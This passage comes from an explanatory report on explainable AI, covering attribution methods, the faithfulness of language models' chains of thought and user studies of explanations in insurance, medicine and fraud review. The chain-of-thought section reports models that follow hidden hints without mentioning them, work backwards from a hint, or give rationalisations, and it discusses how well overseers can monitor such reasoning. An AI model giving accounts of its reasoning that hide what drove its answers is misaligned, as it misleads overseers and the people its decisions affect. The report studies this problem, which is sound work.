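The same thing can happen in a model with many features because of a property called *linearity*. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Adding other features to systems A and B in this way therefore leaves the hour's attribution of 0.6 unchanged.

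The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Suppose a person ignores the attribution and answers "rising" at random with probability p. They will be right about a share p of rising models and 1 − p of falling ones, which add up to 1. No rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a higher total over all the models it might be used on. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model is sensitive to a suspected shortcut.

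The proof assumes that the reference includes values outside the small range in question, as a black image or a training set normally does. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The formal statement also assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to features with more than a few distinct values.

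The attributions are still true under the theorem, since the hour does account for the difference of 0.6 from dusk. Someone who knows more about the model, for instance that its score never falls during the night, could still draw a correct inference from them. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is reliable for questions about extremely small changes. The theorem concerns the worst case, but the researchers also report failures on average over a range of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

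Researchers do draw the inference that the theorem undermines. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which a team took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and then querying the model repeatedly. The guard could, for example, enter a time ten minutes from now and read the score.

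### From the model to the world

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Oh and Jin distinguish checking whether a model is reliable (its predictions match what happens) from checking whether an explanation is faithful (it matches the model). Neither check compares how the model reaches its answers with how the world produces the outcomes. They argue that even perfect results on both checks would leave this gap.

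Suppose, for example, the network that detects collapsed lungs by finding the chest drain is used only where every patient with a collapsed lung already has a drain, so its predictions are always right. Even if the explanation correctly names the drain, it would be wrong to conclude that drains cause lungs to collapse. A doctor knows this from medicine, not from the model. When the feature is less familiar, such as a faint texture in the tissue, perhaps nobody knows whether it is a sign of the disease or of its treatment.

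One objection is that a reliable model gives good grounds for belief even if no one knows why it works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions, but not for claims about causes and mechanisms. They allow that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis if it fits independent theory or evidence, or if an experiment can test it.

### Should one explain black boxes at all?

If a simple explanation matched a black box on every input, it could replace the black box; if it doesn't match, it is wrong for some inputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) concludes that people should design readable models from the start. She warns that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. She gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where readable models might replace black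 boxes.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. It argues that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where a single error matters little, and that most people never try to build a readable model. It notes that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's proprietary black-box model.

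Whether readable models are accurate enough depends on the task. Concept bottleneck models matched a standard network at grading knee X-rays, but were less accurate at identifying birds and on ImageNet. They are also only partly readable, since a deep network still finds the concepts in the image. For a loan application with 20 fields, it makes sense to try a readable model first, and a lender who hasn't tried one can't claim to need a black box. The case for replacing the black box completely is much weaker for photographs and free text.

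Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but argues that her remedy does not work for large language models, because nobody can replace one with a decision tree. He proposes using a readable model to make the decision instead. For a benefits claim, a language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities, would draw the conclusion. An official could then inspect or challenge each step. But the language model would still have to translate the text into the network's variables, which Leonelli calls the most uncertain part of the design. The paper does not show that such a system works.

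An imperfect explanation can still help to find faults. LIME's explanations, for example, showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", and anyone could confirm this by counting the word in each class. A developer who checks a wrong explanation may lose only a few hours. A person refused a loan usually can't check the reason given, so a false one may lead them to correct the wrong thing.

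## Is a model's explanation in words its actual reasoning?

Suppose an insurer's language model rejects a claim for water damage and explains that the customer reported the damage after 41 days, while the policy allows 30. The claims officer can understand this explanation without knowing what a Shapley value is, and she can check the dates in the file. But even if the dates are correct, she still doesn't know whether the model rejected the claim because it was late.

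### Reasoning, justification and rationalisation

A stated reason is part of a system's reasoning if it helped produce the answer, if changing it would change the answer accordingly, and if the system applies it to similar cases. Suppose a model's explanation for rejecting a claim is that the customer reported the damage after 41 days, when the limit is 30. The delay is part of the model's reasoning if it contributed to the rejection, if the model would have accepted the claim had the customer reported the damage within 30 days and nothing else counted against it, and if the model rejects other claims made after 41 days.

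The words "nothing else" matter because correcting one ground for rejection doesn't change the decision if another is enough by itself, as with the two bad factors in a loan application.

A *justification* is a reason that supports a decision, whether or not the decision was based on it. Suppose the model's stated reason for rejecting the claim was lateness, but the actual reason was the customer's postcode. The claim was late, so the rejection is still correct under the policy. But the model may accept an equally late claim from another postcode, which an officer who believed the stated reason would not expect. A *rationalisation* is a reason that played no part in the decision and was composed afterwards, though it can still be a good justification.

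Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set similar criteria for the steps a language model writes before its answer. Each step must matter, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite would not affect the answer. The answer must depend on the steps, and the steps must include every critical cause. The steps should also be logically sound, but Barez and colleagues do not require this, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning. They also do not require the text to record every internal calculation.

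Some systems are designed so that the explanation they give is their actual reasoning. Shen's predictor of clinical-trial outcomes adds up terms to make its prediction and gives those terms as its reasons. A program that reaches its answer by a proof can print the proof. A language model's explanation, however, is not guaranteed to match how the model reached its answer.

### Common-sense explanations before and after the answer

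*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment with explanations written before and after the model chose an answer. It used CommonsenseQA, a set of about 9,500 questions on everyday life, each with one right answer and two wrong ones. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Crowd workers saw each question with its right answer and explained why that answer was the most appropriate. One wrote of the hamburger question, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

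CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations) uses two models. Rajani and colleagues trained GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, on the crowd workers' texts to write new explanations. BERT then received the question, the explanation and the answer choices, and picked an answer. In the version they called reasoning, GPT received the question and the choices but no answer, and continued from "commonsense says". In the version they called rationalisation, GPT also received an answer and continued from "because".

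These are BERT's results on the development set, questions that the researchers kept out of training:

| What BERT received at test time | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Question only | 63.8% |
| Question and GPT's explanation, written before the answer | 72.6% |
| Question and human explanation | 89.8% |
| Human explanation without the question | 84.5% |
| Question and human explanation with no word from any answer choice | 67.6% |

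GPT's explanations raised accuracy by nearly nine points, so they affected the answers. It is harder to tell whether they worked as reasons. The crowd workers knew the right answer, and 58% of their explanations contained it. BERT could pick the right answer from their explanations 84.5% of the time without seeing the question, probably in large part by matching words. Adding the explanations to the question raised accuracy by 26 points, but by only about four when the explanation shared no word with any answer choice, which was true of only 23% of them.

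GPT's explanations revealed the answer less often. About 43% of them contained an answer choice, and only 21% of those contained the choice the model then picked. Rajani and colleagues reasonably conclude that the explanations did more than point to an answer.

They also asked people to guess the answer from an explanation without seeing the question. People chose the same answer as the model 42% of the time, whether they read GPT's explanations or its rationalisations. Guessing among three choices would give 33%, and human explanations led people to the human's answer only 52% of the time. GPT's explanations and rationalisations were often identical or differed only in word order, so a reader could not have told which had come before the answer.

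In a more direct test, the researchers rewrote 50 of the explanations to be misleading, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. BERT's answers therefore depended on the explanations, which is necessary if it was reasoning from them. But the sample was small, and in the paper's example the original explanation repeated one of the answer choices word for word. Rewriting it removed a clue to an answer as well as any reason it gave.

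Other results fit less well with the idea that the explanation is the model's reasoning. On a harder version of the dataset, with five choices per question, BERT answered 55.7% of questions correctly with GPT's explanations and 56.7% without them. For many of the questions BERT got wrong, GPT's explanation named the right answer. For a question about where to store spare linens, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer was the only place for them, but BERT chose something else. An analyst reading that explanation would find a reason for an answer the system did not give.

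A system also could not apply some of these reasons to similar cases. To explain why people knit, GPT wrote "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing". This supports the right answer, "relaxation", but it implies that a warm bath is not relaxing, so it would lead to the wrong answer if the same question were asked about a bath.

### What chains of thought leave out

In CAGE, one model passes the explanation to another, so researchers can replace it and see whether the answer changes. A current language model usually writes both the reasoning steps, called the *chain of thought*, and the answer. Each word it writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so the steps can influence the answer. But the input also still includes the original prompt, and something in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the steps.

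Training does little to prevent a model's stated reasoning from differing from its actual reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a chain of thought is judged by its answer. People then read the text as a report of how the model reached that answer, although nothing in training made it one.

Barez and colleagues summarise a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues tested chains of thought by biasing the prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions with the right answer always in the same position. The models then often chose that position for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed arguments for whichever answer the models had reached.

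Researchers at Anthropic tried the same idea in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. They put a hint such as "the answer is C" in the prompt and looked at cases where it influenced the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

Barez and colleagues also cite studies that examined models' internal activity. In one, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a stored table of approximate sums. Asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct and gives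 95, but the description leaves out part of how the model did the sum.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as false ones. Any short text must leave out most of a network's computation. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving the models more computation raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written steps even if the steps never mention it, for example by changing which facts the model writes down.

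This is a good argument against treating every omission as proof that the text had nothing to do with the answer, but it helps the claims officer less. If the model followed a note in the file that read "probably fraud" and wrote only about the dates, the dates may well have contributed to its answer. She still could not predict what the model would do with the same dates and no note.

Such notes may be harder to trace than the hints in these experiments. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's views, such as a political leaning, before asking a question to which those views might be relevant. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, such as a mailbox search. It was either a plain summary or raw material,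 such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to follow it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool rather than a message, and when they had to infer the preference. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the models. The researchers also measured a related gap in how often the models followed a preference without recording it. Telling the models to attribute every relevant fact to its source narrowed this gap on seven models but widened it on four.

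Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether an answer had been tailored to the user. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, and access to the chain of thought raised it by at most 0.019 compared with reading only the answer. The study measures the content of the chain of thought and does not test whether it caused the answer.

Many researchers nonetheless treat a chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and estimate that 21.7% of them depend on this assumption. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers. Newer models will not necessarily be easier to check. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought gives an overseer less help in detecting misbehaviour.

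### When the text has to carry the computation

In 2025 Emmons and colleagues argued that a language model's chain of thought may be a rationalisation if the model can reach its answer before writing anything, but that a model that needs intermediate results to reach the answer has to write them down, where a reader can find them. Similarly, a person can add 36 and 59 in their head and explain it afterwards, but most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and the written working is then part of how they get the answer.

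Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They added hints pointing to a wrong answer to difficult science questions that each model could otherwise answer. Simple hints stated the wrong answer, while complex hints gave a rule that the model had to use to calculate it. All the models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, frequently without mentioning them. Most models followed complex hints without mentioning them little more often than chance would explain.

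Dhoot and colleagues could not determine which of two explanations accounts for the result. The models may have been unable to work out the complex hints without writing out the steps, or they may have become less willing to follow a hint once they had to spell out the calculation. Models also differ in what they need to write down. Most of them needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did. A chain of thought that one model needs for a computation could therefore be optional for a more capable model.

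Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether a model settles on an answer before its written reasoning shows one. They trained a probe, a small model that tries to predict the final answer from the larger model's internal numbers, and applied it at successive points in the text. At each point, a second language model read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer. If the probe can identify the answer long before the second model can, the larger model is still writing out deliberation after it has settled on an answer.

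On questions that mainly require recall, the probe was well ahead from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the two accuracies rose, where 0 means equal rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the graduate-level ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the graduate-level questions, accuracy based on its text rose more slowly than accuracy based on its internal state.

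Passages where a model revises its reasoning seem to reflect internal changes. Boppana and colleagues found such passages almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, but they could not consistently show that the written and internal changes happened at the same moment.

Even a chain of thought that contributes to the answer may contain many steps that don't. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often move from tentative guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the text ends. The remaining steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping once the answer was stable shortened the text by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. An analyst who looks for the decisive reason in the last paragraph may be reading steps that had no effect.

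These results support trusting written steps as the model's reasoning on hard problems, but many of an analyst's cases are easy. Checking two dates against a 30-day limit takes a current language model very little computation, so it could reach a rejection before it writes any explanation. The officer therefore has the least assurance that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning in the cases where it looks most obviously right.

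### People misreport their reasons too

People also sometimes give reasons that played no part in their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it could have had an effect. Position also influenced the language models in Turpin's experiments, and they too gave other reasons for their choices.

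Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues for holding people's and machines' explanations to a common standard. When a city council bans tall buildings, the public wants the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, not scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that a machine that takes over a human's official role should normally face the same demand, and that an explanation can be good enough even if it is highly simplified and does not describe the system's inner workings.

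Zerilli's standard also requires an explanation to let people predict what the system will do with other inputs, at least as well as human explanations do for human decisions. The stated factors must be ones that would reliably lead to the same outcome if events were replayed. An explanation that omits a decisive hint fails this test, since the outcome changes when the hint is removed. He makes exceptions for malfunctions and for cases where nobody can tell whether a reason makes sense.

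Zerilli was writing about classifiers, such as systems that score prisoners' risk of reoffending, and not about chains of thought. He saw no reason to think that a classifier's explanations would be less faithful than a person's, partly because such systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, whereas a parole officer might secretly know the prisoner. The lack of a motive to deceive doesn't settle whether a language model's explanations are faithful, because Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no such motive and their explanations were still wrong.

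The comparison with people shows that it is unreasonable to demand that a machine's explanation reproduce its whole computation. It also supports accepting a justification when the only question is whether a decision was correct. If the policy sets a 30-day limit and the customer took 41 days, the officer can uphold the rejection regardless of how the model reached it.

It does not excuse a false account of how the model decides. Institutions don't rely only on people's accounts of their own motives. A parole board can require its members to declare conflicts of interest, and another body can review their decisions. An insurer may also use one model for all its claims, so a hidden preference for certain postcodes would affect every customer, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the cases she handles.

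The officer can also test the model by submitting the same claim with the report dated within 30 days, and then the late claim with a different postcode. The insurer couldn't test an employee this way, because the employee would remember the first file, but earlier submissions don't affect a model that starts afresh each time. Because a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, she should submit each version several times.

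## Do explanations help analysts make better decisions?

An accurate explanation of the model is useful to the claims officer only if it helps her decide claims better. Researchers test this by having people make decisions with and without explanations, because nobody can tell from the explanation itself. People tend to like explanations and often agree with the model more when they get them, but they seldom decide more accurately than people who see only the prediction.

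### What an experiment has to measure

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like an explanation or say it increases their trust, whether they can predict what the model will do with a new case, whether they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong (*appropriate reliance*), and whether they make more correct decisions. An explanation can improve any of these without improving the others.

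Suppose an officer has to accept or reject 100 claims, with the help of a model that is right about 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 claims) | 70 | 76 |
| Overrules the model when it is wrong (20 claims) | 12 | 6 |
| Agrees with the model | 78 | 90 |
| Decides correctly | 82 | 82 |

The analyst's accuracy is the same with and without explanations, but with them she accepts 14 of the model's errors instead of 8. Researchers would miss this if they measured only accuracy, which shows no effect, or only agreement with the model, which they would report as greater trust.

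To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need to compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. If the comparison group sees neither, researchers may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the prediction. They also need to know how well the person and the model each do alone to tell whether combining them was worthwhile.

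Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, went back over studies that had reported a benefit from explanations and added the model's own score to the comparison. Four of the cases were:

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Predicting income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
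| Predicting nutrition | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Estimating house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

In all four, people using the model did better than people working alone, but worse than the model would have done by itself. If only accuracy mattered, it would have made sense to use the model without a person.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to how well the combination performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks went better. Combining the two helped when the person was the stronger partner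 and did harm when the AI was.

An experiment also has to include cases where the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but participants saw only correct advice, so anyone who agreed with all of it would have got a perfect score.

### More agreement, whether the model is right or wrong

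In most of those earlier studies, the model was much more accurate than the people using it, so they could add little. To give people a better chance, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, was positive or negative. The model was right on 84% of the reviews. In the third, participants answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the American law-school admission test, and the model was right on 65%. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the model.

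Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's prediction and its confidence score. The rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases. LIME chose some of the highlights, and for others one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrase by hand. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the model's answer.

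On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right. When they saw the model's prediction and confidence score, they got 89%, better than either people or the model alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the predicted answer gave 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other two tasks, people and the model together also did better than either alone, and the explanations again brought no measurable improvement.

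Accuracy stayed level on the beer reviews and logic questions because explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the officer's 100 claims. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious to a human reader, so participants learned to discount its advice.

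People also liked explanations that did not reliably improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases, with a counter-argument whenever the model was unsure, rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw just the confidence score. The two groups did not differ reliably in accuracy.

### Readable models

Rudin's remedy for bad explanations was to use a readable model from the start, but people can misuse a readable model too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw a version with two features and others a version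 with eight. Within each group, only some saw the weights as well as the prediction. The predictions were identical in every condition for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights predicted the model's output most accurately. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions, even though copying those predictions would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate.

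The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for how odd this was and priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't. In principle they could have spotted the mistake, since the weights showed that two extra bathrooms added $700,000. The result was the same in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

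Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The eight-feature model with visible weights, which had the most to read, led to the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The study covered only one kind of model, and its participants were members of the public, so an experienced estate agent might do better. The study is still good evidence that people who can read a model don't always notice its errors.

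### Specialists

Crowd workers have little at stake and no professional knowledge of the task, but there is much less evidence on professional analysts. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. One of the five datasets consisted of real card payments. For each case, participants saw a risk score and, in most conditions, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, accompanied by short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence.

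The researchers compared showing no explanation with showing one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, including the one participants found clearest, which fills in each absent feature independently. None shortened the slowest reviews either. Three versions, however, clearly raised confidence. With the conditional version, which can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times the odds without an explanation.

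Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether the usual automatic tests predict how people respond to explanations. Explanations that did better on deletion tests did not seem clearer to participants or make them more confident. Participants tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, although researchers often recommend short explanations because they are easier to take in. So a vendor's good score on such a test is not evidence that its explanations will help a fraud team.

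The study describes the rise in confidence as a risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The worry is reasonable, but analysts can become more confident without accepting more wrong answers, and five professionals are too few to show how fraud analysts in general behave.

Medical studies have found much the same. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' average accuracy was 66.2% alone and 72.3% with the AI's predictions, and adding explanations did not improve it significantly further. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% once they also had SmoothGrad maps. The last increase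 was not statistically significant, so comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the effect of the maps. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they examined, or 15.7%, to have a low risk of bias.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong, which neither of the results above shows. The participants were hospital clinicians in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations and 231 did not. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

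| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73%. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11 points. With heat maps, the drop was about two points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023) likewise concludes that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. Explanations are supposed to be most useful in cases like this one, where the model is using the wrong cue.

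Explanations in words have been studied less. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly checked whether language models' diagnoses are correct and have neglected how the models' explanations influence physicians.

Technical training does not solve the problem. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools, one of which was SHAP, and surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Jude (2020), summarizing the study, reports that the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. A developer who misreads a SHAP chart might pass a faulty model on to an analyst, along with a chart that seems to support it.

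### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA's explainable AI programme ran user studies with about 12,700 participants. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, many through crowdsourcing sites, so the total is weak evidence about intelligence analysts in particular. When the programme ended, its managers wrote that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They had also asked the team that studied the psychology of explanation for a computational model, a program that could predict how well an explanation would work. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead.

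*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's last manager, lists the main lessons of the user studies. Users prefer systems that explain their decisions. An explanation improves their performance only if the task is hard enough for them to need it, and the effort of interpreting it can make their performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong. This agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found on book reviews but conflicts with their results on beer reviews and logic questions. The results may depend on whether the user knows enough to recognise the error once the explanation points to it. Turek gives no figures that would settle this.

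The programme had some successes. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a model that detects collapsed lungs by showing radiologists other X-rays, some of which the model had classed as collapsed. A program chose the examples that would best teach the user why the model had made its decision. The radiologists became better at predicting the model's answer than at predicting the condition itself. This could be useful, even though it doesn't show that their diagnoses improved, because a radiologist who can tell that the model will miss a collapsed lung when there is no chest drain knows when to ignore it.

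Another tool helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has tampered with so that a hidden trigger in the image makes them give a wrong answer. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automatic detectors. However, this is a task for a security specialist with time to investigate a single model, not for an analyst with a queue of cases.

One of the programme's teams, at Oregon State University, had 124 people study an AI that plays a simple strategy game. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe the experiment in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. Participants tried to predict each of 14 moves, and at the end described how the AI made its decisions. Some saw saliency maps, others saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected, others saw both, and the rest saw neither. Only those who saw both described the AI significantly better than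 those who saw neither. Participants' success at predicting moves varied greatly from one move to the next, and there was no sign that any group improved with practice.

### Why people accept wrong answers

One cause of over-reliance is the time it takes to check explanations. Suppose the claims model is wrong about one claim in ten and the officer needs five minutes to check an explanation against the file. She then spends 50 minutes for every error she could catch, and more if she misses some. Accepting every answer may be a sensible use of her time, even if it's bad for the customers whose claims the model got wrong.

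Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they accepted its wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn by being right. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard but the explanation made the answer easy to check, for example by highlighting the path so that anyone could see whether it ran through a wall.

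Few of the explanations in this report are that easy to check. If the explanation is that a customer reported damage after 41 days, the officer can look up two dates, but there is nothing she can look up to check a Shapley value of 0.3. A heat map shows where the evidence is supposed to be, but the radiologist must still read the X-ray to know whether it is there.

People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which listeners agreed with a person who gave an explanation, even when the explanation was wrong. One way to test for this, which most studies omit, is to give people worthless explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this with clinicians, randomly shuffling the features and their contributions in 10 cases without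 telling them. If the shuffled explanations reassured clinicians as much as the real ones did, the content of the real ones could not be what reassured them.

### Remedies

One possible remedy is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate all the prices before learning about the model. Participants who later saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes as well as those who did not see them. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not randomly assign people to decide first or later. The comparison is between separate experiments, so other changes in the design may have contributed.

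Their fourth experiment tested a different remedy more cleanly. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's inflated price than the others did, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. An insurer could similarly have software flag claims unlike those in the training data. But the software would catch only the kinds of oddity it can recognise, and a shortcut can also mislead a model on ordinary cases.

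In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several ways to make people think. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than adding explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction will tend to choose one that is less effective at reducing over-reliance.

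Bansal and colleagues tried varying the explanation with the model's confidence. People saw reasons for the model's answer and, when its confidence was low, also saw reasons for the alternative. They then agreed with the model less often on the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Making people doubt the model may not be enough, because they also have to find the right answer themselves. The method also doesn't help when the model is confident but wrong.

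Warnings have a similar limitation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants classified images of tissue from fictitious patients with the help of a biased AI. Warnings about possible errors reduced how much of the AI's bias participants adopted. In the dog-breed experiment, by contrast, a warning led people to reject the faulty classifier only if they also had TCAV scores.

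Dodge and colleagues had more success with a structured review, adapted from the US Army's practice of going over an operation after it ends. The user predicts what the AI should do next, watches what it does, uses the explanation to work out why, and then writes down what she has learned. In an experiment with experienced strategy-game players who had no background in AI, those who followed this procedure found more of the AI's real flaws and raised fewer false alarms than those who had the same explanations without it. The researchers did not test the steps separately, so the benefit may have come from predicting first, writing things down or spending longer on each decision.

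The review suits someone who is deciding whether to trust a system at all and has a few hours to examine a sample of its decisions. An officer with 100 claims a day could not do this for every claim. Even making their own decision first takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save. An insurer might therefore require that step only for large or unusual claims, and for a random sample of the rest to show how often its staff accept the model's mistakes.

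## What can an auditor or an affected person establish from an explanation?

An insurer can check how often its staff accept a model's mistakes, because it has the files and can query the model. The customer gets only a letter about one decision. An auditor, who examines a system for a regulator, a court or the owner, has to judge thousands of decisions with only the access the owner allows. Loans are a well-documented example, because American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s.

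### What an audit has to show

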